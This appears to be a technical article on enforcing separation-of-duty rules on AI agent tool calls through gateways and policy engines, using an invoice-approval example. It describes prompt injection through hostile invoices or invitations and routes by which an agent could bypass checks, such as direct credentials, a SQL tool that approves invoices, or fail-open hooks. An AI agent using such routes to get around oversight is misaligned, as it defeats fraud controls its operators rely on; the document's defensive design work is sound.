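# Checking separation of duty on every AI agent tool call with runtime policy engines

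## Separation of duty, policy engines and the path of a tool call

Separation of duty is a security principle that requires two or more people to divide the steps of a sensitive task. For example, the person who enters an invoice may not also approve it. Some companies now hand such steps to AI agents, programs in which a language model selects each action and carries it out by calling functions in business software. A policy engine can check each call against written rules before it runs.

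The main purpose of splitting duties is to deter fraud. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) gives the example of an employee who both creates and approves purchase orders, and so can approve a phony one and pocket the money. If different people must do the two steps, the thief needs an accomplice and is more likely to be caught. The second person also has a chance to catch honest mistakes. Simon and Zurko trace the idea in computing to Roger Needham's 1973 remark that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one because no single accident or betrayal can open it.

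Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, established separation of duty as a principle in commercial computing. Military security was mostly concerned with who could read secrets, whereas businesses cared more about keeping their records correct, which required different mechanisms. Separation of duty does not stop two people who agree to cheat. By Simon and Zurko's account, Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for a step at random, so that two colluders would be assigned together only by chance.

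### Static, dynamic and object rules

Two actions that the same party may not both perform form a conflict pair. Rules about such a pair come in several strengths.

A static rule forbids anyone to hold the permissions for both actions. Permissions are grouped into named roles, such as "purchasing officer", so an administrator can enforce the rule from the role lists alone, before anybody does any work. A dynamic rule lets one person hold both permissions but restricts their use. The simplest version forbids anyone to have both roles active at the same time, but an employee can still create an order, switch roles and approve it. A stricter version bars anyone who has used one permission from using the other. An object rule only forbids performing both actions on the same invoice, so the same person may enter one invoice and approve another.

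In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland used the example of a purchasing department to argue for object rules. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them against the goods received, and supervisors authorize payment. A static rule would limit each group to its own step. Nash and Poland observed that in real offices an idle officer helps to enter a backlog of invoices and a supervisor verifies a complicated one, but officers never verify invoices they entered themselves. Rules that are too rigid also weaken security. If only one authorized person is in the office over lunch and the system blocks that person, the staff will borrow a password. Nash and Poland's remedy was to let a second authorized user repeat the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, which frees the first user to do the later step.

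Under their rule, a user may act on a data item only if the user has authority for that type of transaction and has carried out no other transaction on the item. The second condition is rather broad. It would stop a clerk who entered an invoice from later attaching a missing delivery note, if attaching counts as a separate transaction. Simon and Zurko described two looser variants. Operational separation forbids giving one person roles that together cover every action in a business task. History-based separation allows such roles but forbids one person from performing every action in the task on the same object. Read literally, history-based separation is too loose for invoices, because in a three-step task one person could enter and approve an invoice as long as someone else released the money. A rule that names the conflict pair avoids both problems.

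### The object rule as a formula

Let H be the action history, meaning the trusted record of who did what to which object. Each entry is a triple (p, a, o): party p performed action a on object o. For a conflict pair a1 and a2, the object rule is

deny (p, a2, o) if (p, a1, o) ∈ H

Simon and Zurko picture H as a three-dimensional grid of yes-or-no entries, indexed by principal (the identity under which a user or program acts), action and target. Checking the rule means reading one entry. If the two actions can happen in either order, a second version of the rule is needed with a1 and a2 swapped. An invoice has to be entered before anyone can approve it, so one version is enough for entering and approving.

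Nash and Poland proposed keeping the history on the object itself. Each invoice carries a label with one slot for every type of transaction, and the system writes the user's ID into the slot when the transaction succeeds. The system later checks whether the same ID appears in any other slot. If somebody changes the invoice in a way that invalidates an earlier step, the system clears that step's slot and the step has to happen again.

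Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr showed that the standard model of role-based access control cannot express Nash and Poland's rule, and they extended the model with an execution history. The rule depends on what a particular person has already done with a particular invoice, but roles only connect people to kinds of action. Even a static rule can fail without a history. Suppose an employee places an order, loses the permission to place orders, and then gains the permission to pay for them. The employee can then pay for that order without ever having held both permissions at once.

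### Tool calls, the Model Context Protocol and gateways

A tool call is a structured request by an AI agent to run a named function with given arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for making such requests. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* the participants are a host, which is the AI application; a server, which is a program that offers tools; and a client, which the host creates to talk to one server. The client sends a `tools/list` request to learn which tools exist and what arguments they take, and a `tools/call` request to run one. A call to approve an invoice, leaving out some routine fields, would look like this:

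```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "approve_invoice",
            "arguments": {"invoice_id": "4711"}}}
```

The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model finds and invokes them on its own judgment. It requires servers to implement access controls but leaves the form of those controls open. In April 2026 Microsoft pointed out that, as a result, the protocol has no built-in step for evaluating policy before a call runs. Developers have to add one, often in a gateway, which is an intermediary between the client and one or more servers.

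The protocol keeps no state that such a check could use. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July removed sessions, so each request is independent and any copy of a server can handle it. The release also moved the tool's name into an HTTP header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. The name is enough for a static rule such as "this agent may never call `release_payment`". An object rule also needs the invoice number, which is in the arguments, so the gateway must either read the message body or rely on an optional feature in which the client copies chosen arguments into headers.

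### An invoice and four rules

Consider a company whose finance system offers agents four tools: `create_vendor`, `enter_invoice`, `approve_invoice` and `release_payment`. Agents A1 and A2 act for an employee called Dana, and agent B1 acts for her colleague Lee. Invoice 4711, from vendor V9, is for 18,000 dollars. The company has four rules:

- R1: whoever enters an invoice may not approve it.
- R2: whoever created a vendor may not release payment to it.
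- R3: invoices above 10,000 dollars need two different approvers, neither of whom entered them.
- R4: nobody approves an invoice from a vendor in which they have an interest.

R1 is the object rule with `enter_invoice` as a1 and `approve_invoice` as a2. R2 has the same form, but `create_vendor` applies to a vendor and `release_payment` applies to an invoice, so the check has to look up the invoice's vendor first: deny (p, `release_payment`, i) if (p, `create_vendor`, vendor(i)) ∈ H.

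R3 requires counting approvals, and the natural place to do this is `release_payment`. That call may run on an invoice above the limit only if H contains approvals, in any order, by at least two parties who did not enter the invoice. If one of Dana's agents enters invoice 4711, Lee's approval is not enough to pay it, and a third person has to supply the second approval. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device that enforced part of such a rule, which financial institutions used to authenticate payment messages. One officer from each of two teams had to confirm a payment, in either order, before the device would produce its code. But clerks typed in the details without identifying themselves, so the device could not check whether one of the two officers had also done the typing. R3 does not count an approval by whoever entered the invoice, so it depends on a reliable record of who that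 was.

R4 depends on a link between a person and a vendor, such as a shareholding, rather than on past actions. That link may not be recorded in the finance system. Nash and Poland discussed conflicts of this kind, in which the data concern the user, and thought they would be very difficult for a standardized product to predict.

### The path of one call

Suppose A1 has entered invoice 4711 and A2 now calls `approve_invoice` on it. The gateway intercepts the call. It is the enforcement point, the component that lets a call through or stops it. The gateway queries the policy engine, which is the decision point and determines whether the call is allowed.

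Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a standard form for that question. Members of the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for digital identity, approved it as a final specification in January 2026, as Jordan (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, announced. A request names a subject, an action and a resource, and may add a context. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, worked out how to fill in those parts from a tool call. Following their draft, the gateway would turn A2's call into something like this:

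```
{"subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "dana"},
 "action":   {"name": "approve_invoice"},
 "resource": {"type": "invoice", "id": "4711"},
 "context":  {"agent": "A2"}}
```

The invoice number comes from the arguments, which the model wrote. The model can get an argument wrong, or an attacker can cause it to write a different one. Dana's name and the agent's come from the access token, a signed credential that accompanies the call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a model cannot hallucinate or manipulate a claim in the token.

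The request alone is not enough to apply R1, because it doesn't show who entered the invoice. Many policy engines are stateless, meaning they store nothing between calls and decide only from the request and the data sent with it. Cedar, the policy language in AWS's product, excludes stateful operations by design, partly so that evaluation finishes quickly. The gateway, or a service beside it, therefore has to look up the history and the invoice record and attach what it finds: Dana entered the invoice, the vendor is V9, and the amount is 18,000 dollars.

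H contains (Dana, `enter_invoice`, 4711), so under R1 the engine returns `false`. The gateway refuses the call, and the finance system never receives it. If B1 had made the same call for Lee, and Lee had no interest in V9, the engine would have returned `true`. The gateway would then have forwarded the call, the server would have run it, and after it succeeded the gateway would have added (Lee, `approve_invoice`, 4711) to the history. Without that entry, a later check of R3 would miss Lee's approval.

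Under default deny, the engine refuses any call that no policy expressly permits. AWS's gateway works this way once an administrator attaches a policy, and a policy that forbids a call overrides any that permits it. This suits duty rules because the company can grant approval rights broadly and then forbid the conflicting cases. Default deny does not protect against a gap in the history, however. The object rule denies a call when it finds a matching entry, so if the entry for A1's work is missing, the engine treats Dana as someone who never touched the invoice. The engine must therefore also refuse a call when the history lookup fails or is incomplete.

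### What agents change

A conventional payment program runs its steps in an order that a programmer fixed and an auditor can read, but an agent chooses its calls at run time based on the text it is given. That text may include hostile instructions in a supplier's invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. AWS concludes that security designers must treat the model as an untrusted actor and put the check outside the agent. Microsoft tested a setup that relied only on written safety instructions, using 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The test was small, Microsoft has a toolkit to promote, and the figure probably would not carry over to other models, but a fraud control that fails at anywhere near that rate is weak.

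An agent can also hold both duties. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists giving agents every available tool as a common mistake. An agent with all four finance tools could create a vendor, enter its invoice, approve it and pay it with no human involved. Static rules look more attractive for agents than they did for the staff in Nash and Poland's office. Agents don't take breaks, and a company can start a second one when it needs to, so it can easily give one agent the tools for entering invoices and another the tools for approving them.

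But two agents can act for the same party. A1 and A2 have different names and could have different tools, yet both work for Dana, who can instruct one to enter a false invoice and the other to approve it. Simon and Zurko described an older form of this problem, in which one user has several login identities, and held that duties must be separated between users rather than between principals. For agents, the p in the formula has to be the accountable party, meaning the person or unit that answers for the agent's actions. AWS's guidance warns against losing track of the user as a call passes through the system, because every call then runs with the agent's own permissions. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) likewise treats the user, the agent and the relationship between them as inputs to the decision.

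Speed and number also make the history more important. Every step in a fraud by Dana's agents could pass a check of one call at a time, because Dana is allowed to enter invoices and, in general, to approve them. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that its toolkit judged calls individually and did not yet connect a series of permitted calls that together did harm. For a known conflict pair, the engine needs only the first call's entry in the history when the second call arrives, so it does not have to recognize the series.

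## Turning a company's duty-conflict list into checks on tool calls

A company that runs its purchasing, payroll and accounts on an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system often already has a library of duty conflicts, because its auditors test for them. The library would normally include rules like R1 and R2. But these rules are mostly written for checking what people have permission to do, so the company has to convert them before using them to check tool calls.

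### How an ERP rule library is built

In SAP's ERP system, users open each program with a transaction code, such as FB60 for posting a vendor invoice. SAP Access Control, a product that searches for duty conflicts, comes with a rule set, and SAP's *Building a Rule Set* describes its layers. The top layer contains risks, such as a user being able to both maintain vendor records and start payment runs. Each risk of this kind joins two or more functions, which are business tasks such as "Maintain Vendor Master Data". A function lists the transactions, web apps and program interfaces that someone could use to carry out the task. Each entry includes the permissions it requires, down to the field values that distinguish changing a record from displaying it.

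The software generates a separate rule for every way of combining the transactions. Two functions with two transactions each give four rules, as SAP PRESS's *Rulesets in SAP Access Control* shows for purchase orders and goods receipts. Larger risks multiply fast. SAP gives the example of a risk with three functions, containing 21, 46 and 34 transactions, that applies to three systems:

21 × 46 × 34 × 3 = 98,532 rules

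The software allows up to 1,679,615 rules for one risk. SAP community contributor alessandr0 explained that this limit covers only combinations of transactions, each of which splits further into combinations of permissions.

These libraries contain far fewer risks than generated rules. Saviynt, an identity-software vendor, sells its own libraries. Its *AAG Risk Ruleset for SAP S/4* lists more than 240 risks for SAP's current system, and its *AAG Risk Ruleset for SAP ECC* lists more than 200 for the predecessor. In *Number of risks / rules*, an old thread on SAP's forum, a user setting up a demo system counted about 16,000 active rules at the transaction level. Anyone porting a library to agents should start from the couple of hundred risks and ignore the generated rules, because most of them describe routes through SAP screens that an agent may never open.

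*Using Advanced Controls* (Christie, 2026) describes Oracle's version, which groups roles and privileges into "entitlements", equivalent to SAP's functions, and adds filters that exempt certain users or business units. Oracle advertises more than 6,000 entitlements and access points for building controls. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365, a rule consists of two duties (bundles of privileges), a severity, a description of the risk and a note on mitigation. Microsoft warns that saving a new rule does not check it against existing roles.

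365 Community's *D365FO Security Myth*, by Alex Meyer, reports a flaw in the Dynamics design. Meyer gave a test user every privilege in the system without assigning any duties, and the check found no conflict. He helps develop a competing product, but the test is easy to repeat. Rules for tool calls can have the same flaw, because a rule that names `approve_invoice` misses any other tool with the same effect.

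### Could do both, or did do both

An ERP library normally tests whether one user could perform two conflicting duties. Compact's *The lessons learned from did-do analytics on SAP* calls this "can-do" analysis and contrasts it with "did-do" analysis, which searches the documents that people posted. A can-do report might list 2,000 users who can create both purchase orders and purchase invoices. A did-do search might then find that only one of them had used both permissions in conflict, on a few documents.

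A coarse did-do analysis finds all users who have both created and approved documents, including many people who did nothing wrong. A finer search finds only those who created and approved the same document. This search applies the object rule from the previous section after the event, while a runtime check applies it before the second step takes effect.

Such checks existed before AI agents. Appsian's *Real-Time SoD Detection & Prevention* (2021) describes an SAP add-on that could stop a user who had created a purchase order from recording the goods movement for that order. *ContextNest* (2026) applies a similar rule to documents that AI agents rely on, barring the author of a version from publishing it. The check runs in the interface that changes a document's status, so a faulty or malicious client program can't skip it.

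Companies should keep the can-do analysis of access rights because, unlike a runtime check, it does not depend on a complete history. But access reports alone do not show which transactions people carried out. The Government of Canada's *Follow-up audit on the testing of Delegation of Authority* found that a finance branch had controls for detecting inappropriate access rights in SAP but did not monitor the related transactions.

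### Mapping transactions to tools

The company first exports its duty-conflict list from the ERP system. SAP administrators used to export it as up to ten text files, but newer releases produce a single XML file, according to grcwithraghu's *Introducing the New Ruleset Manager*. The company can then set aside conflicts whose later step no agent can perform, because a gateway can only refuse tool calls. The other conflicts stay on the list, even if an employee performs the earlier step by hand in SAP.

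The next step is to match each transaction to a tool, and sometimes to particular argument values. Compact points out that changing a vendor's address carries little risk, while changing its bank account carries a lot. If both changes go through one `update_vendor` tool, the rule should apply only when the arguments include the bank account.

Every tool an agent can call must also be mapped back to the functions it could perform. Compact found that rule sets often omit transactions that a company has developed for itself, and that people can post documents through workflow tools or web apps without access to the listed transactions. *Access Risk Management in SAP* (Folkerts, Edwards and Sieg, 2023) lists SAP programs labeled "Overview" or "Display" that can also change records. Whoever classifies the tools should therefore test what each tool can do rather than rely on its description.

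### When one tool covers both duties

This reverse mapping sometimes reveals a tool that can perform both conflicting duties. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that companies must enforce duty rules even when an agent could get around them with an alternative tool. Microsoft's MCP server for Dynamics 365 makes this difficult because its general tools let an agent do nearly anything a user can do in the application. For example, `data_update_entities` updates data records, and `form_click_control` selects a control on a form. These tools replace the 13 tools for specific business functions in an earlier version, which Microsoft is retiring during 2026.

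If the finance system in the example worked like this, a rule on `approve_invoice` would never match, because no tool would have that name. For the data tools, the gateway could check the record type and field that the call changes. The form tools are harder to check because a click that approves an invoice and a click that opens a menu are both calls to `form_click_control`, and what the click does depends on the form that an earlier call opened. The gateway would have to track which form is open, and a redesigned form could break the rule.

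Dynamics rejects calls that the agent's security role doesn't permit, but separate roles for entering and approving would not stop Dana from using one agent to enter and another to approve. To apply R1, a developer could write a narrow approval function and offer it through `api_invoke_action`, so the gateway could recognize an approval from the arguments. The company would also have to withhold the form tools and any data tool that can change an invoice's status. Microsoft already blocks agents from the form for configuring duty rules.

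### Choosing the object key

An object rule works only if the gateway can link both steps to the same identifier, the object key. For R1 this is the invoice number. `approve_invoice` takes the number as an argument, but `enter_invoice` does not, because the finance system assigns the number when it creates the invoice. The gateway therefore has to take the number, 4711, from the tool's result and record it in the history. R2 uses the vendor as its key, and the vendor number, V9, comes from the result of `create_vendor`. If one call pays several invoices, the gateway must check the vendor of each.

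If the key is too narrow, an edit can let someone get around the rule. ContextNest attaches its rule to a version of a document. Read literally, it would let Dana publish her own text after Lee corrected a comma, because Lee would be the author of the new version. For invoices, it is safer to use the whole invoice as the key and to count anyone who changes the amount or payee as having entered it.

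A more serious failure occurs when two systems give the same invoice different numbers. Suppose A1 enters an invoice in a purchasing portal, which files it as P-883, and the finance system imports it as 4711. The history contains (Dana, `enter_invoice`, P-883). When A2 calls `approve_invoice` on 4711, the engine finds no matching entry and permits the call without any error.

The gateway therefore needs to translate both numbers into one before it reads or writes the history. The import program can keep a table of matching numbers. Where no such table exists, the vendor number combined with the supplier's own invoice number is a usable substitute, although a typing error in either will break the match. R1 can also include a safeguard. Somebody must have entered every invoice, so the engine can refuse an approval unless the history shows who did:

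allow (p, `approve_invoice`, o) only if (q, `enter_invoice`, o) ∈ H for some party q, and (p, `enter_invoice`, o) ∉ H

With this version, the missing entry for 4711 would have blocked the approval.

Matching records takes work even within SAP, because it keeps logistics invoices and financial postings in different tables. Compact notes that the fine did-do search needs a mapping of document numbers and the coarse one does not. User IDs can be hard to match too. *Benefits and Challenges of Implementing Cross-System SoD Monitoring Using SAP GRC* (Pandya, 2022) describes a development bank that extended SAP's conflict analysis to its treasury, loan and payment systems. The team had to write its own rules for those systems and correct user IDs that did not follow the bank's standard. The project took about ten months.

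### Choosing a scope and counting the rules

A static rule is enough when nobody has a good reason to perform both steps. Lee may need to enter some invoices and approve others, so R1 stays an object rule. R2 could be static in a company with enough staff, since few people need to both create vendors and release payments. In a smaller company, it should apply to each vendor separately.

R2 also needs a long history. Compact warns that changes to vendor records often fall before the period an analyst has chosen to examine. If Dana created V9 three years ago and the history covers only the past 90 days, R2 would let her agents pay it.

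Suppose the company's SAP library contains the two risks behind R1 and R2, with two transactions in each function. The mapping would look like this:

| Function | SAP transactions | Agent tool | Object key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices | FB60, MIRO | `enter_invoice` | Invoice number, from the result |
| Approve invoices | MRBR, FBV0 | `approve_invoice` | Invoice number, from the arguments |
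| Maintain vendors | FK01, FK02 | `create_vendor` for FK01, none for FK02 | Vendor number, from the result |
| Make payments | F110, F-53 | `release_payment` | Vendor number, looked up from the invoice |

SAP would generate 2 × 2 = 4 rules for each risk, or 8 in total. At runtime, FB60, MIRO and `enter_invoice` can all produce the same kind of history entry, so R1 needs only one rule. R2 as the company wrote it also needs only one. But SAP's risk is wider, because FK02 changes existing vendors. Compact calls it a classic fraud to change a vendor's bank account and then process payments to that vendor. Covering this case takes a third rule, which gets the first step from SAP's own change records because no agent tool performs it.

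If the company later gives agents an `update_vendor` tool, it should add a fourth rule for the reverse order. Otherwise Dana could have one agent release a payment and another change the bank account before the money leaves. In general, a risk with two functions needs

d × m1 × m2

runtime rules, where m1 and m2 are the numbers of different actions that the history records for each function, and d is 1 if the steps have a fixed order and 2 if they don't. SAP's example of 98,532 rules would shrink to one if each of its three functions became a single action and the steps had a fixed order. That saving matters because some policy products limit the number or size of rules.

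### Exceptions and compensating controls

Object rules make some exceptions in the ERP library unnecessary. SAP PRESS describes a user who posts invoices for one company code (a unit with its own accounts) and changes vendor records for another. SAP reports a conflict unless an administrator adds an "organizational rule" to suppress it. A rule keyed on the vendor would raise an alarm only if both units used the same vendor. That alarm might well be right, because a new bank account for the vendor could affect both units' payments.

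The runtime check must also include the list's other exceptions. Compact notes that some local finance departments have too few people to separate duties and may rely on other controls instead. SAP lets an administrator attach such a compensating control to a conflict, and Dynamics requires a reason for an override. At Pandya's bank, business managers had to name a control for each risk. The check should store each exception as a record that names the party, the rule, the objects covered, the compensating control and an end date.

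Agents should not inherit these exceptions automatically. A manager who can review forty invoices that Dana entered and approved in a month can't give the same attention to four thousand that her agents processed. Approval before the action is often a better control. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) describes such an approval step for investment trades. If a trade breaches the fund's mandate and the submitter asks for an override, the system holds the trade until someone else authorized to grant overrides approves it.

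### Running the rules in log-only mode

In log-only mode, the engine evaluates every call and the gateway records the result, but all calls go through. Appsian offered this as "allow and report", an alternative to blocking. Oracle has a similar step for its access rules. An administrator can test a "model", which gives temporary results, before turning it into a "control", which creates incidents that someone has to resolve. The company's existing controls must stay in force during the trial, because the gateway won't block forbidden approvals.

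A one-week trial is probably too short. Compact observes that somebody may approve an invoice a month or more after another person entered it, so the trial would miss many pairs of entries and approvals. Running past invoices from the ERP system through the rules can produce results sooner, and the company can then switch on blocking one rule at a time.

The log shows calls that a rule would have blocked wrongly, such as a payment to a vendor whose address Dana had corrected, but not violations that the rule missed. To find those, the company can run a did-do search on the ERP system's documents for the same period and compare the results with the log. If the search finds an invoice that Dana both entered and approved through her agents, and the log shows no violation, the likely causes are an unmapped tool, an untranslated invoice number or a missing history entry.

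## Placing the check so that every consequential action passes through it

A separation-of-duty rule can stop a call only if the call reaches the enforcement point. Complete mediation means that every consequential action passes through that point. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle for computer systems in general in 1975, and agents make it harder to satisfy. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that a single agent action can trigger effects across tools, other agents and outside services in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, their survey of work from 2024 to 2026.

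In the example company, complete mediation means that no agent can change an invoice's approval status without a check of R1. Achieving this depends on where the company puts the check and what other routes lead to the finance system.

### Direct credentials and second routes

Suppose A1 holds a password or API key for the finance system, perhaps from an earlier integration. A1 can then send an approval straight to that system without the gateway checking it. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a checking layer for agent actions, lists other routes operators have to cover, including retries, background workers and programs an agent starts from a shell.

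Designers can easily overestimate how many paths a check covers. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system with the gateway built into its kernel, the core program that controls access to hardware and files. Its author first claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system went through the gateway. A later test found 59 paths, 43 of which went through it. The author withdrew the claim and disclosed six system-call paths that still had no gate. A company with an old finance system and several integrations would probably find it harder to count its paths than someone who wrote the whole kernel.

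*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) measures how much it matters if an agent has a route around the check. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks on a system in which a program called a broker receives a coding agent's requests, decides on each one and carries out those it permits. With the broker alone, 12 attacks succeeded, 10 of them by going around the broker. When a kernel sandbox also cut the agent off from everything except the broker, 2 succeeded. The attacks involved files and code rather than invoices, and Commey wrote both the system and the tests. The result still fits the invoice case well, because an agent with a direct credential can go around any gateway in the same way.

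The company can close most routes around the gateway by keeping credentials away from agents. The gateway holds the login for the finance system, and each agent holds only a token for the gateway. AWS's gateway, for example, keeps one set of outbound credentials for each system it connects to. Network rules should also restrict agents' outgoing connections in case a credential leaks. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages programs in containers), combines a gateway with a policy of this kind.

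If the gateway logs in to the finance system with a single account, the finance system records that account as the author of every invoice and approval. A did-do search would then find one "user" who did everything. The gateway therefore has to pass on Dana's identity with each call, and the finance system has to store it.

Dana can also open the finance system's own screen and approve the invoice that A1 entered for her. An agent gateway won't receive that approval, so the finance system's existing separation-of-duty control has to stop it. To do that, the control must count A1's entry as Dana's.

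ZeroGate recommends testing the routes to a protected action as well as the rules that govern it. An operator should try to call the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, then stop the gate and confirm that no other worker can carry out the action. A log-only trial can't replace these tests because it doesn't block any actions.

### Four places for the check

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compare six placements and find a trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check close to the resource is harder to bypass but has less information about the task. For the finance tools, the choice comes down to a hook inside the agent program, a gateway, the tool server, or the layer beneath it, where the operating system and the database offer quite different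 information:

| Place | Identity available | Other information available | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent program | Whatever the program reports | Tool name, arguments, possibly the task; the result afterwards | Changed settings, or a tool without a hook |
| Gateway | User and agent, from the token | Tool name, arguments, response | Direct credentials, unregistered servers |
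| Tool server | Often only the caller's credential | Arguments, the current invoice record, the result | Another server or screen for the same system |
| Operating system | Process or system account | Files, network connections, programs started | Any permitted connection |
| Database | Database account | Rows and columns that change | Administrator accounts |

A hook is a script that the agent program runs at a set moment, such as just before a tool call. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a hook can inspect the full text of a command and deny it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds a similar check into the program that hosts the agent. The host separates the actions a model proposes from those the host carries out. The paper offers no formal guarantee of safety. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of control functions in agent frameworks, observes that a check at this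 level covers every tool routed through it but misses any tool that a developer forgot to wrap.

Defenses against prompt injection often treat the user as trusted, but a duty rule such as R1 exists to restrain the user. A hook may run on Dana's own computer, and if she can edit its settings, she can switch R1 off. A hook can still save time by warning an agent early, but the company should not rely on it to enforce R1.

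A gateway is out of Dana's control and has nearly everything R1 needs, but it lacks the conversation that led to a call. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and a hostile invitation contains instructions to mail salary data to an outside address. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid token and an outside address, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. A check inside the agent's runtime could trace the request back to the invitation. This gap hardly matters for R1, because it makes no difference why Dana's agent tries to approve her invoice.

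Gateways can still miss tool servers that nobody registered. In April 2026 Microsoft rated its toolkit's coverage of such servers as only partial.

A tool server can read the invoice record as part of the same operation, and its check applies to every client that uses it. But it often receives only the credential of whoever called it. Surapani and colleagues found that each call in Amazon Bedrock Agents carries the identity of a service role but does not identify the human behind it. If A1, A2 and B1 all used one such role, the server could not tell whether Dana or Lee was behind a call. The company also has to write and maintain the check separately in every server, which may be impossible for a server it bought.

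Below the tools, the operating system handles system calls, the requests by which programs open files, start other programs or connect to a network. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts these calls while a tool runs and can block them before the kernel acts, so it can stop a harmful step hidden inside a permitted tool. However, system calls don't show what an action means to the business. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) notes that a network connection could be normal use of a service or the leak of a secret. Similarly, approving an invoice and correcting its due date would both appear as data sent to the database. AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge unclear cases, but R1 has a definite answer, which a model could get wrong.

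The database is the best place to observe real effects, because every approval ends as a change to a row, whichever route it took. It is weaker at identifying who acted, because business applications often log in with a shared account. The database then has no record of Dana unless the application passes on her name.

Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several layers. For R1, the gateway is the best place to start because it has Dana's identity and covers all the registered tools. The database or the finance system can then catch approvals that don't pass through the gateway.

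### When the decision point is down

If the policy engine crashes or doesn't respond, the enforcement point either lets calls through (fails open) or refuses them (fails closed). It must fail closed to enforce separation of duty, but some designs don't do this by default.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2. If it exits with any other error code, the call goes ahead. A2 could therefore approve invoice 4711 if the hook script crashed because the policy engine was unreachable. To prevent this, the script should catch its own errors and exit with code 2. Newer versions of Claude Code also have a setting that blocks the action when a hook fails, but it is off by default.

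If the whole gateway crashes, all calls stop, provided there is no second route. A more dangerous failure occurs when the gateway keeps running but the policy engine behind it does not respond. The developer has to set a time limit and treat a missing answer as a refusal. *Governed MCP* tests this behavior and compares the results with the gateway's own counts of requests and blocks. A tool server that consults a remote engine needs the same time limit. A rule inside the database avoids the problem because nobody can change an invoice while the database is down.

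Commey's broker writes an authorization record before each permitted operation and refuses the operation if it can't write the record. It records the outcome afterwards. If that write fails, the broker reports the failure but can't undo the operation.

If the engine goes down on the last day of the month and the check fails closed, the agents can't pay anyone. Under that pressure, staff might start sharing passwords, as in Nash and Poland's office. The company can limit the disruption by letting read-only calls through, because none of its four rules concerns reading. Staff can approve urgent invoices by hand in the finance system, under its ordinary controls.

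### Tools that accept programs

Even if every call goes through the gateway, the gateway can miss an approval when a tool accepts a program as its argument. Such tools are easy to set up. *Thucy* (2025), a system that checks factual claims against databases, uses a ready-made function from Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases to run SQL, the standard database language, on PostgreSQL databases. Suppose the example company adds a similar tool called `run_sql` so that agents can produce reports. An agent could also send this call:

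```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "run_sql",
            "arguments": {"query":
              "UPDATE invoices SET status = 'approved' WHERE id = 4711"}}}
```

R1 applies to the action `approve_invoice`. Here the action is `run_sql`, the resource is a database, and the invoice number is part of a string. R1 does not match, so the engine permits the call if any policy lets the agent use `run_sql`. The approval happens in the invoices table, after the engine has decided.

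Searching the text for the word "invoices" would catch this query, but many other queries have the same effect, and what some of them do depends on definitions stored in the database. Commey describes the general problem as a gap between names and objects, in which a check approves a name and a later step connects that name to something else. Tools that run shell commands or general code are even harder to check. A shell command can start other programs, including a database client, and Commey concludes that no check of the arguments can make a general interpreter safe.

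Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The credentials and checks that implement an approved policy should allow only the effects that the policy permits. Comparing the two requires translating each effect into the policy's own terms. For example, a SQL update might translate into "Dana approved record 4711". If the controls allow that update when Dana also entered the record, which the policy forbids, the implementation has failed even though the engine evaluated every policy correctly.

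A computer can check the formula only if the policy and the descriptions of effects use a sufficiently simple logic, programs have no unchecked way to act, and α never omits an effect that a call could have. The last condition is restrictive for free-text SQL with write access, because each call to `run_sql` would have to count as a possible approval of every invoice. Dana's agents would lose access to the tool as soon as she had entered one invoice.

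### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to replace the general tool with typed ones, which take specific arguments such as an invoice number. R1 can then match on an action and an object. But developers must anticipate every task. Dana's agent can't tell her how many of V9's invoices arrived late last spring unless someone has built a tool for such questions.

Read-only SQL is enough for questions like this. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that translates questions into SQL, blocks nine types of statement, including insert, update and delete. A database account without write permission is safer than a list of forbidden statements, because the database enforces the permission however the agent words the query. The administrator must also check that no stored procedure gives the account extra rights. For changes, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests pairing each tool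 that acts with one that only proposes, so that separate software can apply the change and keep a history of it.

The company can also use separate credentials for each duty. The server behind `enter_invoice` gets a database account that can add invoices but not approve them, and the server behind `approve_invoice` gets one that can change only the status. This limits the damage from a fault in either server. But this is still a static rule, so Dana can use one agent for each step. Credentials can also lose the details of a policy. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system issues a credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly, but the credential would also let the agent send mail to other people.

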